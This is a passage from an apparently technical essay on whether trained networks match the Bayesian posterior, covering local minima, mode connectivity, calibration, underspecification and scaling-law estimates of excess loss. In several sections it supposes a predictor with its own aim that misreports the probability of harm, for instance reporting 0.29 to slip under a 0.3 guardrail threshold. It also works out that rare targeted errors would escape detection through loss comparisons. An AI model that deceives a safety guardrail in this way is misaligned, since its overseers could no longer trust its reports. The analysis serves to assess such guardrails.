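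This limits what either theory can show about motives. No new mechanisms form in the kernel regime, so a proof that training succeeds there does not address the worry that early mechanisms shape later ones. The outcome can still depend on the random initialization in this regime. The logit for a new question x changes at the rate −Σ K(x, xᵢ)eᵢ, so if the kernel between x and every training question is zero, that logit stays at its random starting value.

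### Bad minima at any width

Ding and colleagues disproved a classical theorem which claimed that networks with one hidden layer, sigmoid activations and at least as many hidden units as examples have no bad local minima. The choice of starting weights can therefore still matter, even in networks this wide.

Their main result covers networks of any depth and width with common smooth activations, provided that the last hidden layer has at least two neurons. For almost all sets of inputs there are target outputs for which the squared error has a bad local minimum. The result requires a minimum number of examples that depends on the input dimension. For instance, ten-dimensional inputs need more than 65 examples.

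They avoid computing the Hessian, which would be extremely difficult in a deep network, by choosing weights at which every small change moves the outputs into the same half of output space, and then choosing targets in the other half. No small change can then bring the outputs closer to the targets. The same step should work for log loss when the true probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. Because the loss is convex, it changes by at least e·(z′ − z) when the logits move from z to z′, where e is the vector of errors. Only the direction of the errors matters, and one can choose true probabilities that produce errors in the required direction.

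This theorem relies on targets that a random choice would almost never produce. A second theorem shows that, with one-dimensional inputs and one hidden layer of sigmoid units, bad minima occur for a set of targets with positive probability. With only one or two examples, there are no such minima for a broad class of activations. Ding and colleagues first conjectured that this would also hold for larger datasets, but dropped the conjecture when their proof failed at three examples.

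None of this conflicts with the convergence theorems, which concern training paths from particular starting points. The counterexample shows that bad minima exist, but not how often training reaches them. Because they exist, an explanation of why large networks train well has to include the initialization and the path, not just the shape of the loss.

### Saddles and connecting paths

Before these theorems, researchers mostly relied on an argument about dimension. If the loss were equally likely to curve up or down in each of 100 directions, independently, the chance that it curved up in all of them, as at a local minimum, would be about 1 in 10³⁰. Bengio and colleagues used this kind of reasoning in 2005 to support, but not prove, a conjecture that the average error of large networks depends little on their random initialization. Dauphin and colleagues argued in 2014 that saddles greatly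 outnumber poor local minima in high-dimensional problems. But the curvatures of a real network are not independent, so the calculation is only suggestive.

A more direct test compares finished networks. In 2018, two groups found that low-loss curves connect separately trained solutions. Later work focused on straight lines. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) defines the barrier between two networks as the largest amount by which the loss of any weighted average of their parameters exceeds the average of their two losses, weighted the same way. The networks are linearly connected if the barrier is about zero.

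The two-weight network shows why a barrier can be misleading. Its optimal settings (1.18, 1.18) and (−1.18, −1.18) give the same predictor. The saddle at (0, 0) lies halfway between them and creates a barrier of 0.193 nats. Reversing both signs in one setting doesn't change the predictor, but it makes the two settings identical and removes the barrier. Larger networks have the same problem, since reordering their hidden units, together with their weights, doesn't change any output.

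In 2022, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that typical trained networks are linearly connected after a suitable reordering of their units, meaning that the loss does not rise much along the straight line between their weights. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports that later work usually found no such connection between the raw weights, but often found one after accounting for symmetries like this reordering.

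Aligning two transformers often takes more than reordering their units. Theus and colleagues also match attention heads (the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use) and rotate the vector that carries information from layer to layer. With these additions, they report the first straight paths with low or zero barriers between independently trained GPT-2 language models. One of their methods searches for the alignment by minimizing the task loss, and ordinary training would not necessarily find the path that this search finds.

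Other language models appear to have larger barriers between them. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) compares ordinary pre-training with several methods that use low-rank matrices to save memory. At every model size and throughout training, the barriers between models trained with different methods were about 2 to 8, which *Beyond Perplexity* interprets as evidence of separate basins. This is compatible with the finding of Theus and colleagues, because they searched for an alignment and the models in *Beyond Perplexity* came from different training methods.

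A zero barrier also has more than one explanation. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes recent work in which very wide models became linearly connected without alignment, apparently because the merged model behaved like an ensemble, which averages its members' outputs. Since log loss is convex in the logits, averaging the two networks' logits creates no barrier, even if the networks have learned quite different things. A zero barrier therefore doesn't establish that they behave alike on new questions.

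### Loss curves that follow convex theory

Convex theory also predicts some features of language-model training surprisingly well. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) compared loss curves with an upper bound derived for convex problems. The learning rate sets the size of each training step. One common schedule keeps it constant for most of training and then reduces it to zero. The loss drops suddenly when the reduction begins.

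The convex bound drops in the same way. With a constant learning rate, the bound contains a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, and reducing the rate at the end removes that factor. Over 10,000 steps, reducing the rate during the last fifth makes the bound about a fifth lower than keeping the rate constant. The theory also correctly predicts that the best learning rate for another popular schedule, which follows a cosine curve, is about twice as high as for the schedule with a final reduction. Schaipp and colleagues used the bound to choose learning rates for models with 124 and 210 million weights, and obtained noticeably lower losses when they extended training.

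The agreement is surprising because the theory assumes plain gradient descent on a convex loss, while the models were trained with AdamW on a non-convex one. But the bound compares the final loss with the loss at an arbitrary reference point, which could be the local minimum nearest to the start. If a poor basin were roughly convex, a network descending into it could follow the same curve as one descending into the best basin. The curves are therefore good evidence that training proceeds smoothly but only weak evidence about where it ends.

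### Calibration without a global optimum

A network may have some useful properties of the global optimum without reaching it. One such property is calibration. A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, 40 per cent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.4 turn out to be true. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that calibration depends on a much weaker kind of optimality.

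Suppose a predictor assigns a 0.9 probability of yes to a group of questions for which the answer is yes only 70 per cent of the time. Replacing every 0.9 with 0.7 lowers the average log loss on those questions by 0.154 nats. The same kind of replacement improves any miscalibrated predictor, and because log loss is proper, it never lowers the loss of a calibrated one. A predictor is therefore perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment based only on its predicted probabilities can lower its loss.

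Networks cannot apply every replacement rule, so the main theorem considers only gradual adjustments. For log loss, the adjustment may change a logit by at most 4, and the change may not vary faster than the logit itself. If the best such adjustment lowers the loss by an amount G, the calibration error C satisfies

2C² ≤ G ≤ 4C.

C is the largest correlation between the predictor's errors and any slowly varying function of its logit with values between −1 and 1. If adjustments can reduce the loss by at most 0.0002 nats, C is at most 0.01.

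Błasiok and colleagues think that well-trained networks plausibly meet this condition, because a few extra layers could make the adjustment and training would probably have made such an easy improvement already. But the condition concerns the loss on new data. Earlier image classifiers fitted small datasets perfectly and were poorly calibrated, whereas language models train on so much data that their training and test losses are nearly equal.

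Reaching a global optimum also doesn't guarantee calibration if the set of available predictors is too narrow. Let x be uniform between −3 and 1 when the answer is no, and between −1 and 3 when it is yes, with both answers equally common. For x between −1 and 1, the true probability of yes is 0.5. Logistic regression has a convex loss and reaches its single optimum, but its S-shaped curve predicts a range of probabilities over this interval, so it is badly calibrated. A constant prediction of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, though less accurate.

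*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the argument to whole answers from language models, grouping answers that mean the same thing. It assumes that the relevant adjustments would barely reduce the loss of models that have only been pre-trained, both on their pre-training data and on each set of test questions. This assumption seems plausible, but the theory does not prove it.

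Calibration is a much weaker condition than agreement with the Bayesian posterior. A predictor is calibrated if the loss can't be lowered by an adjustment that depends only on the probability it gave. To match the posterior, it must also leave no room for improvement by adjustments that depend on the question itself.

For example, suppose half of a group of drugs have a 0.35 probability of causing harm and the other half 0.05. A predictor that reports 0.20 for every drug is perfectly calibrated. No function of its output can reduce its excess loss of 0.077 nats, because the output is the same for every drug. A guardrail that rejects drugs with a predicted probability of harm above 0.3 would approve all of them. The predictor is perfectly calibrated whether it reports 0.20 because it can't tell the drugs apart, or because it can and has an aim that approving the dangerous ones would serve.

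## Whether runs that reach the same loss produce the same predictor

Researchers have found that networks from different training runs can have the same loss but give different answers to individual training questions, give different answers to questions outside the training distribution, or reach the same answers by different internal methods. These experiments show how much the path of training can affect the way a network handles grammar, statistics or arithmetic. They are only indirect evidence about motives, because none of them tested whether a network chooses its answers for their effects.

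If a run ends with a higher loss than another predictor would have, the cause is the network or its training, because log loss always has a downhill path to the optimum in output space. If two runs end with the same loss, the objective doesn't determine which predictor training produces. This can happen even in a convex problem, such as the logistic regression whose two inputs were always equal in training.

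### Tasks with a known posterior

Nobody can calculate the correct posterior for ordinary text, so nobody can measure how far a language model is from it. Synthetic tasks avoid this problem. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) trained transformers on linear regression. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights. The network receives up to 16 inputs in turn and predicts each one's target, which is the weighted sum of the input's eight numbers plus noise. After each prediction it sees the target, so it can gradually infer the hidden weights.

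The training tasks came from a fixed list. The loss was squared error, which like log loss is convex in the predictions and has a single optimum. Here the optimum averages the predictions of all the tasks on the list, weighting each by its posterior probability. If the coefficients that define each task were instead drawn from a Gaussian distribution, the optimum would be ridge regression, a standard statistical method that needs no list.

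With up to about 64 tasks on the list, the networks performed almost exactly as well as the optimum on those tasks, but badly on new ones. With longer lists, they moved away from the optimum and towards ridge regression. More training data moved the networks towards the optimum for the list when the list was shorter than a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and towards ridge regression when it was longer. Ridge regression solved new tasks well but left the training loss higher than necessary.

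The optimum for the list had a lower loss, so the network or the training procedure must have caused this result. Raventós and colleagues found that both matter. Adding layers or width to a small network raised the turning point, as expected if small networks lack room to store the list, but adding width to a larger network made no difference. A penalty on large weights lowered the turning point. Training small networks four times as long, for two million steps, did not move it.

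### Passing through one posterior on the way to another

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies the same choice in linear regression and two other settings. In one of these, the network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the colour of the next. The paper calls the optimum for the training urns the memorizing predictor, and the optimum for all urns that could have been drawn the generalizing predictor. Both are Bayesian posteriors, with different priors.

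Suppose training used only two urns, one with 90 per cent red balls and one with 20 per cent. A new urn yields 50 red and 50 blue balls. The memorizing predictor assigns probability only to the two training urns. The second is far more likely to produce these draws, so it gives a 0.2 probability of red. The generalizing predictor adds one to each colour's count and gives 51/102, or 0.5. The generalizing predictor is right about the new urn, but the memorizing predictor has the lower expected log loss on the training urns.

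Wurgaft and colleagues trained 72 sets of 11 networks, varying the number of training tasks, network width and context length. Networks with few training tasks soon behaved like the memorizing predictor. Those with a moderate number first came close to the generalizing predictor and later shifted to the memorizing one. Those with many tasks were still close to the generalizing predictor when training ended.

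After an initial period, a weighted average of the two predictors describes the networks' outputs well. If W is the weight on the memorizing predictor, then

ln(W/(1 − W)) = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK.

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in average loss. ΔK is how much more complex the memorizing predictor is, which depends mainly on the number of tasks it stores. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. They fitted α, γ and an exponent inside ΔK to part of the results and used the formula to predict the rest. In linear regression, the formula explained 97 per cent of the variance in the networks' predictions on average. In three of the classification settings, it worked only after they multiplied the estimated complexity of the generalizing predictor by five, so the complexity measure is less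 reliable than the overall fit suggests.

Because the loss is convex and the memorizing predictor is optimal on the training tasks, increasing W always lowers the expected training loss. These networks were therefore moving roughly along a straight downhill path in output space, but slowly. According to the formula, they reach the halfway point at

N = (ΔK/(γΔL))^(1/(1−α)).

With α = 0.5, for example, doubling ΔK/ΔL quadruples the time this takes. As the number of tasks grows, ΔK rises and ΔL shrinks, so the time can become longer than any practical training run.

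Raventós and his co-authors concluded that, above the turning point, longer training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this. In their linear regression runs with many tasks, the distance to the generalizing predictor kept falling, but the distance to the memorizing predictor fell faster. They think such networks would eventually move away from the generalizing predictor, though perhaps only after very long training. For the longest task lists, this is an extrapolation, and the two accounts predict much the same result for a network with a fixed training budget.

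Some networks trained with a constant learning rate levelled off before they reached the memorizing predictor. Lowering the rate during training sometimes took them further, but the effect was fragile. In linear regression, it appeared when the learning rate rose to its full value over 500 steps, but not when the rise took 5,000. The data and the loss were the same in both cases, so this is path dependence in the strict sense. The networks were not necessarily in local minima, because random noise in training at a constant learning rate can also keep a network from settling at the lowest point.

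The path was mostly predictable, though. A formula with three fitted constants described hundreds of runs, which it could not have done if chance events early in training had decided where each one went. The runs had little path dependence but still spent long periods away from the optimum. Bengio and colleagues assume that a predictor converges to the posterior they specify, but these networks first approached a different posterior, and some kept approaching it for the whole of training. The departure was useful in this case because the generalizing predictor does better on new tasks.

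### When training does reach the posterior

Transformers can get very close to an exact posterior when every training example comes from a fresh task. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra tested this in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), using problems with far too many possible tasks to memorize. In one problem, a random one-to-one rule pairs 20 inputs with 20 outputs. After 15 pairs, the exact posterior for a new input gives each of the five unused outputs a probability of one fifth. On new inputs, the average divergence between the transformer's predictions and the exact posterior was 0.0008 nats.

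In another problem, a hidden state changes at random among five possibilities and produces a visible symbol at each step. The network must update its probabilities as the symbols arrive. The average divergence was 0.0001 nats. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds, and the error curves nearly coincided, even on sequences of 30 and 50 symbols, although training had used only 20. On this problem, the runs therefore agreed outside the training distribution as well.

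The paper mainly compares architectures. Mamba and the LSTM read a sequence while updating a fixed-size memory. The MLP is a plain feedforward network that receives the whole sequence at once. Entropy error is the average difference, in bits, between the entropy of the network's prediction and that of the exact posterior. In the recall task, the network must retrieve the partner of an item it saw earlier.

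| Architecture | Entropy error, one-to-one rule | Entropy error, hidden state | Accuracy, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | Chance level |

All four architectures were trained with the same loss function, so the same predictions were optimal for each. On the hidden-state problem, the LSTM's error had a standard deviation of only 0.003 bits across five seeds, yet every run was far from the posterior. Agreement between seeds is therefore no evidence that training has found the optimum. The failures were on questions that training scored, so the loss function did determine the best answers. The network could be unable to express the right function, or the search could have stalled, and the experiment does not distinguish between these causes.

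Results also vary for reasons other than the seed. The transformer in the table has an error of 0.049 bits on the hidden-state problem, while one of nearly the same size that Agarwal and colleagues had tuned for this problem had an error of 0.000075 bits, about 650 times smaller.

A version of the tuned transformer trained without attention in its top two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits on sequences of 20 symbols, which is still small. On 50 symbols its error was 1.79 bits, against 0.029 for the full transformer. For comparison, the entropy of a distribution over five possibilities is at most 2.32 bits. The two networks made nearly the same predictions in training but very different ones on longer sequences, which the training loss didn't include.

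Other work supports the finding that transformers can closely approximate a posterior. *Universal priors* (2026) compared a trained transformer with an exact Bayesian estimator in cases simple enough to calculate. The gap between them was small compared with the exact estimator's regret, the extra error from not knowing the true prior. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes experiments by Reuter and colleagues, who compared transformers with posterior samples from slower standard methods. The transformers often came close to these samples, and often stayed close when the test data differed from the training data.

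### One hundred versions of BERT

Natural language leaves far more undetermined than these synthetic tasks. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. All copies started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the initial weights of a small added classifier and the order of the training examples.

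On 9,815 new examples from the same source as the training data, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, but two copies still gave different labels to about 7 per cent of the examples on average. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 examples and all were wrong on 526. On the remaining 2,763, or 28 per cent, some copies were right and others wrong.

The copies differed much more on a diagnostic set designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. It usually works, but fails when the first sentence is "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the second is "The lawyer visited the doctor". McCoy and colleagues tested five kinds of sentence on which this shortcut gives the wrong answer and guessing would score 50 per cent:

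| What makes the shortcut fail | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object change places | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| A prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| A relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| A passive verb | 0% | 4% | 1% |

All the copies failed on passive verbs, so random variation in fine-tuning can't explain that failure. On the other four kinds of sentence, the random choices strongly affected what each copy learned about syntax. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the copies would have differed even more if each had also been pre-trained separately.

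McCoy and colleagues attribute the variation to many local minima that are equally attractive to the network, but local minima are not needed to explain it. If sentences that break the shortcut made up one in a thousand training examples, getting all of them wrong would lower accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, much less than the 1.2-point gap between the best and worst copies. Training would then do little to correct the shortcut, even if the loss were convex in the weights. They also measured accuracy, not log loss, so copies with similar scores may have had somewhat different losses.

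Small differences in test accuracy can be misleading. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a smaller task, recognizing paraphrases. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of test error between runs was 0.80 percentage points, but it would be an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited test set. Most of the difference between runs came from which examples happened to be in the test set. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation reflected real differences in how well the runs predicted on the training distribution. Optimization may have stalled in the worse runs, but test error alone cannot distinguish this from overfitting.

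### Barriers between runs

Comparing the weights of the 100 copies gives a better test of the local-minimum explanation. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) summarizes a follow-up study by Juneja and colleagues, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022). They grouped the copies by whether the loss stays low on a straight line between their weights. The groups were essentially the same when they sorted the copies by accuracy on the sentences that break the word-overlap shortcut. Copies that used syntax were in one region of low loss and copies that ignored word order were in another, with a barrier of higher loss between them.

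Non-convexity plays a part here, because a loss that is convex in the weights cannot have a barrier on the straight line between two solutions. Reordered hidden units are unlikely to explain this barrier, since all copies began from the same pre-trained weights. But the two groups performed almost equally well on the training distribution, so neither was stuck at a noticeably worse predictor. Training could end at either solution because their losses are nearly the same. The barrier may explain why a copy that had started towards one solution did not drift to the other, though this is less certain because a curved path of low loss may still connect the two groups.

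This result is close to finding the separate stable groups that Hebbar and Hubinger proposed looking for, but it comes from comparing finished networks rather than disturbing them during training. The groups differ in whether they use word order, and nothing in the result suggests that they differ in motives.

Raventós and colleagues also found barriers. Networks trained on long lists of tasks were in the same region as a network trained on unlimited tasks, but barriers separated the unlimited-task network from those trained on fewer than 8,192 tasks. The networks separated by barriers had different training data and therefore different objectives, so one would expect them to end in different places even if training had no path dependence.

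### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar expected loss on the training distribution, as happened with BERT. Which predictor it returns then depends on details such as the random seed, which developers usually pick for convenience.

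They distinguish underspecification from a structural failure, in which the best predictor on the training distribution is the wrong one to use. In one of their examples, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they considered suspicious, and a network that diagnosed cancer from photographs relied on the marks. The marks contain real information about the diagnosis, so the best predictor uses them. More training would not remove this fault, and every run should have it. With underspecification, some runs have a fault and others with equal scores don't.

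Training the same network several times and testing every copy on questions chosen to reveal a particular fault can show whether runs that reach the same loss produce different predictors. D'Amour and colleagues did this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, and found underspecification in every area. Changing only the random seed could lead networks to rely on different shortcuts. They attribute the variation to a lack of information in the training data. On that account, the loss did not determine the answers to these questions, and better optimization would not have made the copies agree.

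One test they describe changes a single feature of a question and checks whether the answer changes when it should not. Researchers could use this test to look for motives by asking each copy for the probability that a drug is harmful, once with a note that a regulator will act on the answer and once with a note that nobody will read it. The drug is the same in both cases, so a predictor that follows only the evidence should give nearly the same probability. If the note changed some copies' answers more than others', that would be evidence of path dependence in something closer to a motive. Regulators tend to look at drugs that somebody already suspects, though, so the note might also be evidence about the drug, and a changed answer would not prove that a copy has an aim.

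### Repeating pre-training

The BERT experiment repeated only the last stage of training. Repeating pre-training takes much more computation, but *PolyPythias* (2025) does so on an unusually large scale. It adds 45 runs to Pythia, an existing family of language models, for a total of ten random seeds at each of five model sizes. It compares the models' performance on various tasks, their internal representations and how their weights changed during training. It concludes that pre-training is largely stable, with some exceptions.

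This is good evidence against large random differences in ordinary performance, but weaker evidence against differences that are rare or that standard tasks do not reveal. If 5 per cent of seeds led to an unusual predictor, ten runs would include none of these seeds about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰), and a hundred runs would include none less than 1 per cent of the time. The copies of BERT would also have looked stable to anyone who measured only their accuracy on the training distribution.

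### Different algorithms for the same function

Networks can also give the same answers by different methods. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) studies networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do, so that 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. Earlier work by Nanda and colleagues had found networks that place the numbers on a circle and add their angles, a method the 2023 paper calls the Clock. On a clock face, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. These add up to 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60 degrees, which is the position of 2.

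Networks of a similar structure often use another method, the Pizza, which uses the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. For any given sum, all these midpoints lie on one line through the centre, like a cut through a pizza. For example, 8 and 6 add up to 2, and their midpoint is in the direction of 210 degrees. 11 and 3 also add up to 2, and their midpoint is on the same line but on the other side of the centre, at 30 degrees. Numbers directly opposite each other, such as 11 and 5, have their midpoint at the centre, where all the lines cross, so the network can't determine the sum from it. The network can resolve such cases with further circles on which it arranges the numbers differently.

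The method a network learns depends on its width and the strength of its attention, and small changes in these can cause a sharp switch. Many networks run several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel, and some use more complicated methods. Because the switches follow changes in architecture, they are evidence that design choices determine the method, but only weak evidence that chance events in training do.

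Non-convexity may influence which method forms first, but it does not explain why both are possible. The loss depends only on the outputs, so once training has reached one method, switching to the other would not lower the loss. In modular addition the choice hardly matters, because researchers can check every pair of numbers. Nobody can check every question for a language model, and two methods that agree on all the training questions may disagree elsewhere, as the copies of BERT did when the subject and object were swapped. If an aim never changed an answer that anyone tested, comparing outputs could not reveal it. Researchers would have to examine the computation, as they did to tell the Clock from the Pizza.

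## How much misprediction fits into the loss that training leaves

Practical training stops before the loss reaches its minimum. The remaining excess loss limits how wrong a predictor can be on average, but the predictor can still be badly wrong on questions that rarely come up in training.

### From excess loss to average error

Suppose the true probability of yes is P and the predictor reports Q. The excess loss on this question is the divergence

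KL = P ln(P/Q) + (1 − P) ln((1 − P)/(1 − Q)),

and it is never smaller than 2(P − Q)². To check this, hold P fixed and let f(Q) be the divergence minus 2(P − Q)². Its derivative is

f′(Q) = (Q − P)[1/(Q(1 − Q)) − 4].

Since Q(1 − Q) is at most 1/4, the bracket is never negative. So f falls as Q rises towards P and does not fall after that. Its minimum is therefore zero, at Q = P.

Now let ε be the average excess loss over all questions, weighted by how often they occur in training. The average of (P − Q)² is then at most ε/2. An average error cannot exceed the square root of the average squared error, so

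average |P − Q| ≤ √(ε/2).

For ε = 0.01 nats, the bound is about 0.07. The bound scales with the square root of the excess loss, so reducing that loss a hundredfold makes the bound only ten times smaller.

The same inequality implies that errors of at least d can occur on at most a share ε/(2d²) of the questions. With ε = 0.01, errors of at least 0.5 can occur on at most 2 per cent of questions, and errors of at least 0.1 on at most half. The second limit can almost be reached, since a predictor that reports 0.45 instead of 0.55 on half its questions, and is right on the rest, has an excess loss of about 0.01.

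This matters for the stricter thresholds that Bengio and colleagues propose as a margin for error. If a guardrail should block actions with a probability of harm above 0.3, a margin of 0.1 means blocking every action with a predicted probability above 0.2. With ε = 0.01, the inequality guarantees only that this margin is wide enough on at least half of the questions. A margin of 0.3 would raise that guarantee to at least 94 per cent, but it would also lower the threshold to zero, so the guardrail would block everything.

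### One bad answer in a million

Suppose the posterior probability that an action causes harm is 0.9 and the predictor reports 0.01. When the harm occurs, the loss is 4.61 nats instead of the 0.11 it would have been had the predictor reported 0.9. When the harm doesn't occur, the loss is 0.01 instead of 2.30. Weighting these differences by 0.9 and 0.1 gives a large average excess loss of 3.82 nats on this question.

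This penalty raises the average training loss only in proportion to how often such questions appear. The increase is 0.038 nats if one question in a hundred is of this kind, and 0.0000038 nats if one in a million is. A predictor with an average excess loss of 0.01 nats could make this mistake on one question in 382, even though its average error is at most 0.07.

A predictor with an aim could achieve it with a smaller error than this. For example, it could get past a guardrail that blocks anything above 0.3 by reporting 0.29, which would add 0.82 nats to its loss.

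Even if a given loss leaves room for an error, training may still correct it. A type of question that makes up a millionth of a trillion-token dataset accounts for a million tokens, which gives the model plenty of opportunity to learn the right answer through gradient descent. The risk is greater for questions with few similar examples in the data, such as one about the side effects of a new kind of drug.

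### The excess loss of language models

Since the entropy of natural language is unknown, researchers estimate a language model's excess loss by training models of many sizes and fitting a formula, called a scaling law, to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E, the irreducible loss, is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. If E equals the entropy of the text, the other two terms sum to the excess loss.

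Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to more than 400 models in 2022 and obtained E = 1.69 nats per token. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published plot and obtained 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. They found that the original optimizer stopped before it converged because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. The 2022 paper also reported an interval of only 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that determines how model size should grow with computing power. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted data from the plots again and found an interval more than forty times as wide as the reported one.

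The correction lowers the estimated excess loss of Chinchilla from 0.227 to 0.157 nats per token. Hoffmann and colleagues trained this model, which has 70 billion weights, on about 1.4 trillion tokens. Both estimates are extrapolations, because the formulas were fitted to models with at most about 16 billion weights. For a model with a trillion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens, the corrected formula gives 0.061 nats per token, though current models use different data and training methods.

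By the inequality above, an excess of 0.157 nats limits the average error to at most 0.28. This limit applies to the probability of any yes-or-no property of the next token, because merging the possible tokens into two groups never increases the divergence. The limit is weak, but Chinchilla's actual errors may be smaller and may not concern anything important. Much of the excess may come from small errors about wording.

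Variation between training runs is much smaller than the estimated excess. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.0082 nats between models with 300 million weights that differed in initialization and data order. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports standard deviations between 0.00021 and 0.00318 nats, depending on the training settings, for a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on three separately sampled sets of a billion tokens.

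The following table converts these quantities into frequencies of the error in the central example, where the predictor reports 0.01 instead of 0.9:

| Quantity | Nats | Frequency of the error with the same cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's excess loss, original fit | 0.227 | 1 in 17 |
| Chinchilla's excess loss, corrected fit | 0.157 | 1 in 24 |
| Standard error of the corrected E | 0.03 | 1 in 130 |
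| Variation between runs, 300 million weights | 0.0082 | 1 in 470 |
| Variation between runs, 1.5 billion weights, largest | 0.0032 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Variation between runs, 1.5 billion weights, smallest | 0.00021 | 1 in 18,000 |

An error on one question in a hundred would stand out from the variation in loss between runs. An error on one in a million would raise the loss by only about 1/55 of the smallest variation in the table, so a developer who compares total losses would not notice it.

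A larger test set doesn't solve this problem. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, measured losses on 838 million held-out tokens. A one-in-a-million question would come up about 840 times in a set that size. But if the losses on single tokens are independent and have a standard deviation of 3 nats, chance alone shifts the average by about 0.0001 nats, 27 times as much as the error does. To find the error, someone would have to score those 840 cases separately.

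Models with similar losses can still differ in what they get right, as the copies of BERT did. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion weights from eight random seeds. Perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss, was relatively stable, but accuracy on benchmarks varied greatly, even when only the initialization changed.

### Why the irreducible loss is uncertain

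No training run reaches E, so its value depends on how the formula continues beyond the data. Here are two possible curves, with x for computing power relative to the smallest run:

1.80 + 0.400x^(−0.300) and 1.75 + 0.445x^(−0.242).

A curve with a lower E and a slower decline fits almost equally well. Between x = 1 and x = 100, the two curves never differ by more than 0.005 nats, which is within the variation between small training runs. But at x = 100, the first curve implies an excess loss of 0.100 nats and the second implies 0.146.

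Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, show that this ambiguity is common. Fitting a scaling law is itself a non-convex problem, and researchers usually run a local optimizer from many starting points and keep the best result. On four published sets of training runs, this method's fitting error was 2 to 180 per cent above the lowest possible. Other fits matched the data at least as well, but their forecasts of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Better optimization alone does not remove the ambiguity. In a synthetic example, two fits within 1 per cent of the optimum still differed by a factor of about 75.

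The choice of formula adds uncertainty. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to the same 117 training runs on computer code. The formula above gave E = 0.219, while a more flexible one fitted slightly better and gave E = 0. If the entropy were really zero, a good enough model could predict every token of a program with certainty. That is hard to believe, since programmers choose names and comments fairly freely. The formula that fits better therefore doesn't necessarily give a better estimate of the entropy.

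Forecasts of total loss are easier to check, because researchers can train a larger model and measure its loss. *Meta Models* (2026) fitted the standard formula to 81 runs and tested it on seven larger ones, which used up to 333 times the computing power of the largest of the 81. The formula's predictions were off by 0.149 nats on average, almost as much as Chinchilla's entire estimated excess. A method that also predicted the formula's errors was off by 0.009 nats. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula whose extrapolation error is 3.9 times smaller than the standard formula's. But an accurate forecast of the next model's loss doesn't show how much of that loss is excess. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) notes that E dominates the loss at large scale, so the excess becomes a small difference between two large numbers, one of which is uncertain.

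E may also differ from the entropy even if the fit is perfect. Suppose all the models in the series can read only the last few thousand tokens, and earlier text would have improved their predictions. More weights and data would not remove the extra loss from this limit, so E would include it as if it were irreducible, and the estimated excess would be too low.

### A minimum weight for safety questions

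The bounds so far apply to questions that appear in the same proportions as in training. A guardrail queries the probability of harm before every release, so a type of question that is one in a million in training could be one of the most common in deployment. Bengio and colleagues address this with Requirement 5.17, which makes the training objective a weighted average of losses on individual questions and gives safety-relevant questions a total weight of at least τ. Safety-relevant questions include the guardrail's own questions and every question whose released answer could change the probability of the harmful event.

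Giving a whole question more weight does not move the optimum, unlike counting every yes twice.

If the objective is log loss minus its entropy term, it is easy to calculate what the requirement buys. Safety questions contribute at least τ times their average excess to the total, so their average excess is at most ε/τ. For ε = 0.01:

| Weight of safety questions (τ) | Limit on their average error | Largest share of them on which the predictor could report 0.01 instead of 0.9 |
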